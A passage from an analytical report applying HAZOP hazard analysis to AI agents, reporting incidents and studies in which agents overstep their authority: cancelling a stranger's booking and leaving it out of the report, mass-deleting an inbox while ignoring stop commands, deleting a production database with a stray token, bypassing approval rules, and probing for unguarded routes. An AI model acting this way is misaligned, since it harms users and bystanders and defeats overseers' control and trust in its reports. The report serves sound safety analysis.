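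Several relevant risks were already known by then. In 2023, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranked missing ownership checks as the top risk for this kind of software interface. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, it warned that the model could be "overly agentic" and take risky actions without first asking permission. Six days later, NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* covered a second Anthropic report, in which the company said the model had sent emails nobody authorised. OpenClaw agents had also deleted much of one user's inbox and, according to Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), sent unwanted messages to another user's contacts.

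| Deviation | Possible without hindsight? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Books before the window opens | Yes | The window is a visible rule, and EARLY leads straight to it |
| Books every class | Yes | The request sets no limit |
| Bypasses the website | Yes | OpenClaw's ability to run programs was well known |
| Cancels another member's place | Yes | The agent needs a cancel function for the user's own bookings, and OTHER THAN asks whose booking it cancels |
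| Acts on a question | Partly | Anthropic had warned about unapproved actions, but the exact question came later |
| Tests on a live booking | No | The idea of a test comes from the agent's own message |
| Looks for an undo too late | Partly | Irreversible actions were a known danger, but not this system's inability to restore a place |
| Keeps trying a full class | Yes | Refreshing the page is what people already did |
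| Leaves the stranger out of its report | Yes | PART OF applied to any report leads to it |

Six of the nine rows pass, two pass in part, and one fails. In the row that fails, the agent cancelled someone's place and described this as a way to find out whether the system would allow it. A team in March could easily have imagined an agent cancelling a place to move its user up the queue, but nothing in the guideword suggests cancelling one as a test. A software engineer who had once tested something on a live database might have thought of it. If the team had written only a rule against jumping the queue, the agent might not have treated a "test" as a violation.

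The team also could not have known that the server lacked an ownership check. The usual HAZOP procedure allows for this, because the team first works out the consequences as though no safeguard existed. It would have recorded that a stranger could lose a place, and only then asked whether the server prevented it. In March, nobody on the team knew. If the team had assumed that any commercial booking system would make such a basic check, it would have dismissed the row.

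These verdicts are still too generous. Someone who picks nine rows after reading about the incident will pick the ones that matter, but a team in March would have had to find them among the other cells of the matrix. A better test would give the design intent to people who have never heard of the case and count how many write down the cancellation.

A team that wrote the row might still have taken no action on it. One missed gym class is trivial compared with a chemical release, so the team could have given the row the lowest severity rating. But many other members used the booking software, and an agent that could cancel one stranger's place could cancel others. A team that rated the severity for a single booking would miss the risk to those other members.

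### Which actions would have prevented the harm

Replacing the agent's open access with three functions would have prevented both the early bookings and the cancellation, as long as the booking function checked the date and the cancel function checked whose booking it was. The agent could not then have sent the harmful requests, even if the server would have accepted them. This action has to include removing the agent's general browser and its ability to run programs, because the agent could otherwise use them to bypass the three functions.

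This action would make the assistant much less capable. Bird wanted broad permissions because they let an agent improvise, and even after the incident he wrote that they were worth granting. A developer would also have to write a new set of functions for each booking site. The resulting assistant may be of little use to someone who wants one agent to handle every chore.

The software company could have fixed both weaknesses on its own server, which would also have protected members from dishonest people and ordinary scripts. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT, told Information Age that AI did not create the weakness and only found it faster than a person would. But Bird had no control over the server, so a team studying the agent could only ask the company about its checks and plan for the possibility that they were inadequate.

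TechRepublic recommends giving agents credentials with narrow permissions. This is sensible in general but would have done little here, because the agent was already using an ordinary member's account and the server accepted that account's request to cancel someone else's place.

If the agent had asked Bird for approval and said plainly that it was about to cancel another member's reservation, the stranger would probably have kept their place, since Bird was alarmed when he found out. The harness would have to enforce the approval, however. Krebs on Security reports that an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's inbox despite being told to "confirm before acting". Approval would also protect less well against the early bookings, because they benefited Bird at other members' expense and he might well have agreed to them.

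The rule about undoing changes would have helped only if the agent had confirmed that a cancellation was reversible before making one, rather than relying on a plausible guess. In one of Aikido's runs, the system immediately gave the cancelled place to the next person on the waitlist, so restoring it would have meant taking it from that person.

The remaining actions deal with other problems. A limit on bookings would have reduced how many places the agent took early, but even one early booking would have broken the gym's rule. An hourly limit on attempts would not have stopped a cancellation that worked the first time. With a list of changes, the user would have found out only after the stranger had lost the place, though the list might have helped the gym's staff give the place back.

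The day after ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which was behind the May guidance, responded with advice for the public. ASD (2026) tells individuals to restrict agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review and approve what they do, particularly where other people may be affected. Almost anyone would consider booking a gym class a low-risk task. The danger came from the access the agent had while doing it. A team would notice this danger by examining the tool calls but could miss it by judging only the request.

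## Checking the guidewords against recorded agent failures

Researchers have collected hundreds of cases in which an agent did something its user did not want. If the matrix has no cell for one of these failures, a team using it would probably overlook the same failure in a new system. Most of the recorded failures do fit a cell, but this is weak evidence for the method, because almost any failure can be classified under a guideword as broad as OTHER THAN after it has happened. The failures that do not fit are more informative. They suggest that the agent's memory needs its own node and that a team has to ask some questions about safeguards that the guidewords do not cover.

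### How often agents exceed their authorization

Zhang and colleagues based their test, AuthorizationBench, on 44 real cases from news reports, online forums, policy documents and research papers. They turned each case into a task in a simulated environment, then made 242 more tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. They ran all 286 tasks with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs. Every task had a permitted way to complete it, so the agents never had to choose between overstepping and failing.

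The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and in 18.9% in the third. A team should therefore study the model and its harness together, much as the braking study had to include the processors the software ran on.

Several of the findings bear on how a team fills in a worksheet.

In 91 pairs of tasks, the same unauthorized action did direct harm in one version and none in the other. The agents overstepped in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 20.8% of the harmless ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when the action was harmful, so a team can't assume that an agent will hold back because an action would do harm.

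In the matched pairs, everyday pressure led to more overstepping than malicious text did, for every model and every harness. A company that leaves its agents' hazards to the security department may therefore miss the more common cause of overstepping.

The overall rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%), but the effect varied by model. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%. "Use a higher reasoning setting" is therefore not a dependable entry for the action column.

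In 31.8% of runs, the agent consulted the user before finishing the task. It overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. Adjusting for the model, harness, effort and subject area barely changed the result, and the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower when the agent asked. This association may not mean that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limit is easy to see.

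A bigger problem is that the questions often come too late. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both asked a question and took an unauthorized action, it asked its first question after the first unauthorized action. If a worksheet lists "the agent asks the user" as a safeguard, the harness has to hold the action until the answer arrives.

Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks three times with each combination. The agents completed the task within their authorization in 75.7% of single runs, but did so in all three runs only 63.6% of the time. Because results vary between runs, one clean test run is weak evidence for dismissing a cell.

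The runs lasted about five minutes at most, and a model played the user. The rates may not hold for jobs that last for days, or for busy people who approve things without reading them.

### An inbox deletion and a missing node

The 14 situations that Zhang and colleagues identified belong in the worksheet's column of causes.

| Where the pressure comes from | Situations |
|---|---|
| The user's request and settings | The request leaves its extent unclear; a phrase has two readings; goals conflict and the user has not ranked them; a standing setting conflicts with the new request |
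| What the agent remembers | An expired instruction still seems to apply; information from another session looks relevant; a large input crowds out an early detail |
| What the agent finds on the way | An urgent item sits beside the one requested; the documentation is out of date; social expectations have changed; somebody without authority argues for an action; malicious text orders an action; a forged document appears to approve one |
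| The route to the goal | The permitted route takes more steps than a shortcut |

The six nodes of the agent loop cover most of this, but none covers memory. In February 2026, an agent deleted a user's inbox because of a memory problem.

Willison (2026) reproduces an account by Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. She asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses the earlier conversation to make room for new input. The condensed version left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk. From her phone she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent continued until she ran to her computer and stopped it.

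The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and ignored a safety rule. According to Yue, the agent no longer had the rule. This affects the choice of safeguard because firmer wording might help an agent that ignores a rule but not one that has lost it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* points to a memory file whose contents survive compaction, which would have been a better place for the rule. A harness that blocked unapproved deletions would be safer still, because it would work even if the model lost the rule.

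The deletion fits the cell of the tool-call matrix that applies the guideword NO to "authority used". The failed attempts to stop the agent fit LATE at the stopping node. But these cells would not necessarily lead a team to the cause. At the "receiving the task" node, the team would ask whether the agent received the instruction to wait, and it did.

A memory node would cover what the harness keeps, condenses and discards during a run, and what it carries over to the next one. For this node, PART OF suggests a summary that keeps the task but drops a condition, LATE suggests a permission that remains after it is needed, and AS WELL AS suggests details from an unrelated session. The node would add 56 cells. MORE might also have exposed the weakness in Yue's trial, because asking what happens with far more email would have given a team a reason to test a full inbox.

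### A deleted database

The second incident took place on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. It involved PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.

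The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system deleted the volume immediately.

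Rental customers arrived the next morning to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of the customers. PocketOS reverted to a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing bookings from payment records and emails. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data.

Four cells fit parts of this incident:

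- **OTHER THAN + authority used:** the agent uses a token meant for another job.
- **OTHER THAN + target:** it deletes live data while working on the test system.
- **NO + authority used:** nobody asked for a deletion or approved one.
- **AS WELL AS + target:** the backups disappear from the customer's view along with the volume.

The loss required a combination of weaknesses, and a HAZOP normally considers one deviation at a time. That might not have mattered here, because acting on almost any of these rows could have prevented or limited the loss. The request would have failed if the token had been restricted to domains, and a delay would have let Crane cancel the deletion. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that customers who deleted a volume through the website already had 48 hours to change their minds.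 The interface the agent used had no such delay, but Railway has since added one.

A team at PocketOS would still have needed to know what the token could do, and Crane writes that nobody there did. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered narrower tokens but did not make the choice obvious. A HAZOP team that began by ignoring safeguards would assume that any token within the agent's reach could do anything until somebody checked its permissions.

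When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. But the rules the agent listed match those that Cursor and PocketOS had set, so this agent, unlike Yue's, probably still had its instructions and acted against them. Neither case supports relying on instructions alone. Yet in a survey described below, changes to the agent's instructions made up 36% of the longer-term remedies from people who had experienced a failure.

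### Two catalogues of agent failures

Two larger collections allow a broader check. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 Reddit posts from eight communities that discuss AI agents and coding tools. They developed 23 categories of failure and used a language model to find examples. The model identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. They designed the search to avoid false positives, and it missed about a third of the failures in a sample that people had also labelled.

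| What the agent does | Reports | Guideword and attribute | Node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps running without progress | 1,017 | LATE + order and timing | Stopping |
| Breaks an explicit instruction | 863 | Depends on the instruction | Any |
| Departs from the agreed plan | 763 | NO + tool chosen, or EARLY + order and timing | Tool call |
| Misreports what it did | 679 | OTHER THAN + data passed on | Stopping |
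| Spends far more than the task needs | 603 | MORE + number | Tool call |
| Expands the scope of the task | 498 | AS WELL AS + target | Tool call |
| Stops before the task is done | 301 | EARLY + order and timing | Stopping |
| Fails to ask before a serious step | 276 | NO + authority used | Tool call |
| Sounds surer than it should | 237 | None | – |
| Misreports the state of files or services | 213 | OTHER THAN + data passed on | Reading the result |
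| Misreports which tools it has | 204 | OTHER THAN + data passed on | Planning |
| Exposes private information | 163 | AS WELL AS + data passed on | Tool call |
| Meets the measure but not its purpose | 127 | OTHER THAN + arguments | Tool call |
| Plans work that nobody wanted | 117 | AS WELL AS + tool chosen | Planning |
| Gives way to a user who is wrong | 90 | None | – |
| Flatters or apologises too much | 89 | None | – |
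| Bypasses a security control | 88 | AS WELL AS + authority used | Tool call |
| Asks needlessly | 81 | MORE + number | Tool call |
| Acts outside its assigned role | 52 | NO + authority used | Receiving the task |
| Cites a source that does not support it | 52 | OTHER THAN + data passed on | Stopping |
| Gives other agents too much work or power | 42 | MORE + authority used | Delegation |
| Sticks to a plan that events have overtaken | 35 | LATE + order and timing | Planning |
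| Judges its own work too generously | 33 | None | – |

Eighteen of the 23 categories have a reasonably specific place in the matrix. "Breaks an explicit instruction" could go in any cell, depending on the instruction. The remaining four concern the agent's tone or judgement, and most are irritating rather than dangerous. Overconfidence is an exception, because a user who trusts a confident report may not check the work. The matrix could cover it by adding an attribute for certainty, much as the HSE worksheet treated a model's confidence as something that could deviate.

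Ten of the 18 lie outside the tool-call node. The four at the stopping node account for nearly a third of all the reports, so a team short of time should look at stopping next after the tool calls.

Reddit users complained more than three times as often about agents that failed to ask as about agents that asked needlessly, but this does not show which failure is more common. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the number of Reddit reports in a category had almost no relation to how many of those users had experienced it. The users rated needless questions as much less serious than most other failures, and bypassed security controls as one of the most serious. The failures they considered serious also tended to be the ones they expected to be hard to notice. A team that ranked its cells by number of complaints would probably put some of the worst ones near the bottom.

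In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 incidents from two public databases to identify what had gone wrong between the agent and the people who used or encountered it. They sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes, and an incident can appear under several. About two-thirds of the incidents involved systems with little autonomy, such as chatbots.

| What goes wrong | Incidents | Place in the worksheet |
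|---|---|---|
| The agent does more than the user delegated | 261 | AS WELL AS + tool chosen |
| People cannot tell where information came from | 224 | PART OF + data passed on |
| Nobody notices an error before it spreads | 152 | Safeguard column |
| People mistake the agent for a person, or misjudge its role | 88 | PART OF + data passed on |
| The user cannot easily pause or restrict the agent | 81 | Safeguard column |
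| The failure is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 60 | Safeguard column |
| The agent's behaviour drifts over time | 56 | None |
| The user becomes dependent on the agent | 54 | None |
| An old permission spreads to new activities | 44 | LATE + authority used |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | LATE + order and timing, when stopping |
| Nobody can undo or repair the harm | 42 | Safeguard column |
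| The user cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | Safeguard column |

Some recorded failures fit a guideword easily. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it also bought a dozen for about $31, which is a case of AS WELL AS.

The guidewords are poorly suited to drift because analysts use them to compare a single step with the design intent, and drift is a problem only when the steps are added together. Over three weeks, customers talked a Claude agent that ran an office vending business into discounts and free goods until the business went broke. The team could have written a limit on discounts into the design intent, but each concession might have stayed within it.

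The five modes in the safeguard column show a more general weakness in the worksheet. It has room to record a missing safeguard, but no guideword prompts the team to look for one. If the team dismisses a deviation, it never asks whether the user could have stopped the agent. For every agent tool that can change something, it would be better to ask whether the user can see the action, whether there is time to stop it, whether the stop control works while the agent is busy, and whether anyone can undo the result. The inbox agent would have failed the question about the stop control, and the gym agent the question about undoing the result.

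These questions are as much about how a company sets up its agent as about the model. Wang and colleagues found all 12 modes at both low and high autonomy, but in different forms. Of the 60 incidents that left no time to intervene, 54 involved highly autonomous systems. Approval rules need the same scrutiny. Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's access and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

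### What a fit is worth

Finding a cell for a known failure is much easier than predicting the failure. The cell that pairs OTHER THAN with data passed on covers four of the Reddit categories and 1,148 reports, from an invented citation to a false claim that a file exists. A team that had written only "the agent reports something untrue" in that cell would technically have anticipated all of these failures, but the entry would have been too general to be useful.

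People could also disagree about which cell a failure belongs in. An agent that edits a document when asked only for advice could go in the cell for AS WELL AS and "tool chosen" instead of the cell for NO and "authority used". Nobody has tested whether two people working independently would fill in these tables the same way.

Wang and colleagues' check on their own categories has a similar limitation. They sampled 280 database records that their search had passed over and found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing modes. This is some evidence that no common type is missing, but the coders already knew what had happened in each incident and had 12 broad modes to choose from.

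The survey by Mittal and colleagues offers better evidence that prompts are useful. The researchers first asked the 73 users to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of the relevant kind, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. The users then read scenarios of about 150 words, and every category had happened to at least one of them. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery had experienced it, although nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A HAZOP also relies on prompts to bring out failures that people would otherwise miss, but the team has to imagine new failures from one or two words, while these users were recognising past experiences in a detailed scenario.

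### A blind test

A fair test would have analysts list deviations before they know what went wrong, and would then compare the lists with real incidents. *Predicting design-induced error in the cockpit* describes a similar test in aviation, in which 37 analysts used HAZOP or one of three other methods to predict the errors pilots would make during a landing. One of those three, the Human Error Template (HET), produced the most correct predictions and scored best on an index of sensitivity. HET is a checklist of 12 error types, such as carrying out a step too early or on the wrong control.

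Several of HET's error types are close to ordinary guidewords, reworded for pilots, so the result suggests that job-specific wording can help, although Pumfrey's team had found an elaborate vocabulary a hindrance. In *Predicting pilot error*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2009) also pooled predictions from several analysts and methods. The pooled predictions were better than those from any of the other three methods alone, but not better than HET's.

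Hospital studies have compared hazard analyses with incident reports. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* examined 22 reported incidents involving two antibiotics. The FMEA teams had identified the type of 13 of them (59%). Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses. Guidewords might have helped, because applying NO to "give the dose" yields an omitted dose. In radiotherapy, *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that a local FMEA missed 13 of 38 incidents.

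For agents, the test could run as follows.

1. **Choose the systems.** Pick several agents with different jobs, such as a coding agent and a booking agent. Write down each one's tools, permissions and design intent as they stand on a fixed date.
2. **Divide the analysts.** Some teams use the guideword matrix, some use the 23 Reddit categories as a checklist, and some simply brainstorm. All get the same information and the same number of hours. At least two teams use each method, so that the researchers can also measure how far teams agree.
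3. **Seal the worksheets.** Each team gives its finished list to somebody outside the study, who keeps it unchanged.
4. **Wait for incidents.** For the next year, people who have not seen the lists collect every reported failure of those agents, along with failures from the companies' own logs.
5. **Score the lists.** Judges who do not know which method produced a list decide whether it contains each incident.

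The researchers need to set a strict definition of a match before they open the lists. A match should name the action, what it affects and the resulting harm. For the PocketOS deletion, "uses a token from another file to delete the live database" would count, but "uses the wrong credentials" would be too vague. The judges should also record whether the team rated the deviation as important and recommended something that would have prevented it.

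Unless false alarms count against it, a team could do well by writing down everything it could think of. False alarms are harder to score, though, because a deviation that did not occur within the year might occur later. The researchers could instead count the entries a team wrote and the hours it spent for each incident it predicted. They could also recreate a sample of the unmatched deviations in a sandbox and run the agent many times.

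The test would need many incidents. If a method caught half of 22 incidents, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way, too wide to separate a good method from a mediocre one. With 100 incidents it would be about 10 points. Dramatic failures are also more likely to be reported publicly, which is why the companies' logs matter. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two forms of hazard analysis in a blood-thinning clinic with each other and with risks that researchers had identified retrospectively. A study of agents could similarly combine several sources.

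A quicker version could use AuthorizationBench. The analysts would see each task's instruction and tools, but not its list of unauthorized actions, and would write down how the agent might overstep. The researchers would then count how many of the unauthorized actions the agents took were on the analysts' lists. Because the tasks are public, the analysts would have to confirm that they had not seen them, and a language model acting as an analyst might have been trained on them. Analysts would also get no credit for foreseeing an unauthorized action that the benchmark's list omits.

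## Why the list of deviations cannot be complete

A HAZOP team can cover every class of deviation in the attributes it has chosen, but it cannot list every deviation within each class. It can cover every class because an agent either acts on the intended target or does something else, and OTHER THAN is defined to include anything that no other guideword describes. In this sense, the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance is correct that the guidewords cover all possible problems.

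This coverage guarantees very little. If a user's calendar holds 300 events, the agent can move any of 299 wrong ones, and the worksheet has a single cell for all of these mistakes. Most of them would have similar effects, but one of the events might be a court hearing. A team can cover the whole class by writing "moves the wrong event" without ever considering the hearing.

### Classes and their members

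In the study of the factory robot, Guiochet's analyst examined 39 conditions that had to hold before, during or after a task. The guideword NO produced 42 deviations and OTHER THAN produced 95, because a guideword applied to one condition often had several meanings. For example, the robot could treat a false condition as true, or a true one as false. Guiochet writes that nobody can formally prove a list of guidewords sufficient, and that no single technique finds all hazards.

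Research on computer-use agents gives some idea of how large the classes are. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected hundreds of cases in which an agent did something unsafe in response to a harmless request, and used software to group them by what had gone wrong. The 87 cases from Claude Opus 4.5 fell into 30 categories, and the 437 from Claude Haiku 4.5 fell into 99. Haiku had five times as many cases and more than three times as many categories, so new kinds of failure were probably still turning up, though the comparison is rough because the two models may fail in different ways. The software also merged Haiku's 99 categories into 29 broader clusters. A worksheet could easily hold a row for each cluster, but few teams would think of 437 separate cases.

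In one category, a vague request to clean up led the agent to delete too much. A team would probably foresee that, but other cases are much harder to guess. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a script that appends one file to another and can safely be run more than once, without appending the same material twice. One agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, so that a later run would find nothing to append. The merged file was correct, but the user had lost the original. The case belongs in the cell for AS WELL AS and "target", but a team could fill in that cell with a dozen sensible examples and not include this one.

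If the design intent lists the allowed means, emptying the second file is a deviation even if nobody foresaw it, and software can block it. However, the team can't judge the consequences of a deviation it hasn't thought of, or decide whether it needs a stronger safeguard. Jones and colleagues also consider it infeasible to write down all of a user's constraints and expectations, at least for agents that take ordinary requests in plain language.

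The guidewords do not help a team find an attribute it left out. IEC acknowledges that the choice of properties is to some extent subjective. The seven attributes of a tool call do not include how certain the agent sounds, and the original six nodes did not include its memory. Both gaps became apparent only from recorded failures. A team might also omit the way a user configures the agent. *CONTRA* (2026) describes an automated search for harmless-looking agent configurations that lead to malicious behaviour without an attacker. A team that examined only the tool calls would have no cell for the configuration, although the team might notice it when looking for causes.

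### Combinations and sequences

The calendar agent's matrix has 280 single deviations, which form 39,060 pairs (280 × 279 / 2). Reviewing the pairs at two minutes each would take about 1,300 hours, or 434 sessions of three hours. There are also about 3.6 million groups of three.

Pruning makes some of this manageable. The tool-call node has 31 useful cells, which make 465 pairs that a team could review in about 16 hours. But this leaves out pairs that span two nodes, some of which are dangerous. Doshi and colleagues mention an agent on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that followed planted instructions to read private files and publish their contents in a public project. Reading files and publishing code are both normal work for a coding agent. The harm came from obeying a stranger's text at one node and passing on private data at another.

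The order of the calls matters too. An agent that can choose among 10 tools at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible sequences, even if each tool can do only one thing. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all.

Most of those 10^20 sequences are harmless or pointless, but there are too many to examine one by one. A team has to reason about kinds of sequence instead, such as any in which the agent reads private data and later writes to a public place. A single rule about one of these kinds covers an enormous number of sequences, but only if somebody thinks of the rule.

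Having fewer tools helps a great deal. The calendar agent's three tools allow only 3^5 = 243 sequences of five steps, and software can check every one in a simplified model of the agent. But the model has to treat all emails with the same label as equivalent, because the text of an email can vary without limit. The leak of the medical appointment was in the text of an email.

### An agent that looks for gaps

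Suppose a team has guarded 95% of the alternative routes to a goal, and the agent finds its permitted route blocked and tries 20 others. If each has an independent 5% chance of being unguarded, the agent has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one unguarded route.

| Share of routes unguarded | 5 routes tried | 20 routes tried | 100 routes tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
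| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the probability below 5% over 20 attempts, the team could leave no more than about one route in 390 unguarded.

An agent that is blocked on one route can try the others, whereas a fault in a plant, such as a failed fuel pump, does not. If a team guards 19 of 20 routes and a fault falls on one of the 20 at random, it meets a gap 5% of the time, so the team has prevented most accidents. An agent that keeps trying routes could still be more likely than not to get through the same guards.

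The calculation depends on four assumptions, and none is quite right. The first is that gaps are independent, but one stolen password might open many routes at once. If all the routes were guarded or unguarded together, the probability would be only 5%, however many the agent tried. The second is that the agent picks routes at random, but an agent that reads error messages and documentation may do better. The other two are that the agent tries a new route every time and that it is willing to use any gap it finds.

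Tests on coding agents suggest that the last assumption is much too pessimistic. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents repair tasks that they could not finish without outside help. After seeing enough evidence of this, the agents made another 38.9 tool calls on average, but only 3.89% of the runs included a request that the researchers classed as unsafe. If each call had carried an independent 5% chance of such a request, about 86% of the runs would have included one. Many calls evidently repeat an earlier attempt or investigate the problem. The researchers counted only five kinds of unsafe request and may have missed others, but the number of calls is still a poor estimate of the number of new routes.

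Forbidding one behaviour can also lead the agent to a similar one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this as a foreseeable problem with forbidding particular behaviours. If an AI's preferred option is ruled out, it may choose the most similar option that the rule does not cover. For example, if a team stops the gym agent from cancelling other members' places, the agent could instead email the person at the top of the waitlist to say that the class is off.

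The argument originally concerned an AI that maximises a fixed measure. A language-model agent may not do that, but it still has a goal that the new rule leaves in place. The post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers whether an AI could learn from examples how to write fairly general restrictions, so that people would not have to foresee every variant. Until somebody shows that this works for agents, a HAZOP team should review the matrix again with each recommended action in place and look for the agent's closest remaining route to its goal. The Danish engineers reached a similar conclusion about their valves and interlocks.

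### Changes after the study

A HAZOP study describes the system as it was on one date. Companies tend to repeat a plant's HAZOP about every five years, according to Pasman and Rogers, because the process and equipment change. Agents change much faster. The experiments reported in 2026 by Jones and colleagues and by Chen, Wei and colleagues used five versions of Claude Opus between them.

A new model usually leaves the list of possible actions the same but changes how likely they are. On the same set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 finished the job and caused the harm the researchers were looking for in 72.0% of cases, compared with 56.2% for Claude Opus 5. The newer model was safer here, but a team that had ranked its deviations by the older model's behaviour would still need to check the ranking. A more capable model can also take routes that its predecessor could not, so the team may have to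 restore some of the cells it removed.

Each new tool adds cells to the analysis. The calendar agent has 392 cells when its three tools are examined separately. A fourth tool would add 56 cells, an increase of 14%, and would raise the number of pairs of cells by 31%, from 76,636 to 100,128. Doshi and colleagues warn that the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to a model, makes it easy to add tools that interact in unexpected ways.

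The data can change without any action by the developer. A user who has only put work meetings in a calendar might start adding medical appointments, and the agent's emails then carry a new risk.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the study. IEC recommends reviewing existing studies at regular intervals, but for an agent it makes more sense to do so after an incident or whenever the agent gets a new model, tool or permission. The review can be short if the team recorded why it dismissed each cell. But if the same people repeat the study, they may miss the same deviations again.

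### Estimating what two teams missed

Two teams that work separately can estimate how many deviations they both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called **capture-recapture**, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then check how many animals in a second catch are marked. Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

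Suppose the first team finds 40 deviations and the second finds 30, with 20 in common.

| | Deviations |
|---|---|
| Found only by the first team | 20 |
| Found only by the second team | 10 |
| Found by both | 20 |
| Found by at least one team | 50 |

The first team found 20 of the 30 deviations on the second team's list, or two-thirds. If that list is a fair sample of all the deviations, the first team's 40 are also two-thirds of the total. The total is then 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two teams found 50 different deviations between them, so 10 remain unseen.

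*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a slightly different formula, known as the Chapman estimate, where n₁ and n₂ are the two teams' totals and m is the number in common:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For these teams it gives 59.5, which is nearly the same. But the usual 95% range runs from about 50 to 70 in total, so the teams might have missed anywhere from none to 20.

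The answer depends heavily on the overlap. With 25 deviations in common, the simple formula gives a total of 48, of which 3 are unseen, but with 10 in common it gives 120, of which 60 are unseen. Someone therefore has to decide carefully whether "acts on the wrong booking" and "cancels a stranger's place" are the same finding. Treating them as different lowers the overlap and makes the teams appear to have missed more deviations.

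**Shared blind spots** usually make the estimate too low. Suppose the agent has 100 dangerous deviations, but 40 of them require knowledge that neither team has. Of the other 60, the first team finds two-thirds and the second finds half. On average, their lists will contain 40 and 30 deviations, with 20 in common, as before. The formula again gives 60, so the teams conclude that 10 are missing when 50 are, and they cannot detect the mistake from their lists.

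A milder version of this problem occurs whenever some deviations are more obvious than others. Both teams find the obvious ones, which raises the overlap and lowers the estimate. Two teams that rely on the same language model would probably have this problem too.

The error can go the other way if the teams have different specialities. A team of security engineers and a team of people who use the agent every day may find more deviations between them but few of the same ones, so the formula will overestimate how many remain. Even so, finding more deviations matters more than improving the estimate.

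Research on agents' logs shows how much a different kind of evidence can help. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to incomplete logs to estimate how many actions none of them recorded. In the one live test, the estimated range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs when the method also used the final state of the system, but in only 10 when it did not. The method fails, with no warning in its output, when an action takes a route that no log itemises. For a HAZOP, running the agent provides a different kind of evidence from asking a second group of engineers.

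Two lists may be too few. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate. Instead of paying for four teams, a company could have the five to eight members of one team each write a list before their first meeting. This would show how much individuals agree, but the discussion afterwards should produce findings that were on none of the lists.

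A developer could also test the estimate by building a copy of the agent's system with known weaknesses and checking what share of them the team's list contains. In two similar experiments on software inspection, researchers put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four documents and asked professionals to find them.

### Finding deviations by running the agent

Automated elicitation looks for unintended behaviour by running the agent many times and adjusting the request. AutoElicit, a system built by Jones and colleagues, starts with an ordinary computer task. A language model proposes a harm that might plausibly occur and a small change to the instruction that makes the harm more likely. The new instruction must still be realistic and must not ask for the harm. AutoElicit then runs the agent, and another model examines what the agent did. If the agent behaved safely, AutoElicit revises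 the instruction and tries again, up to 10 times.

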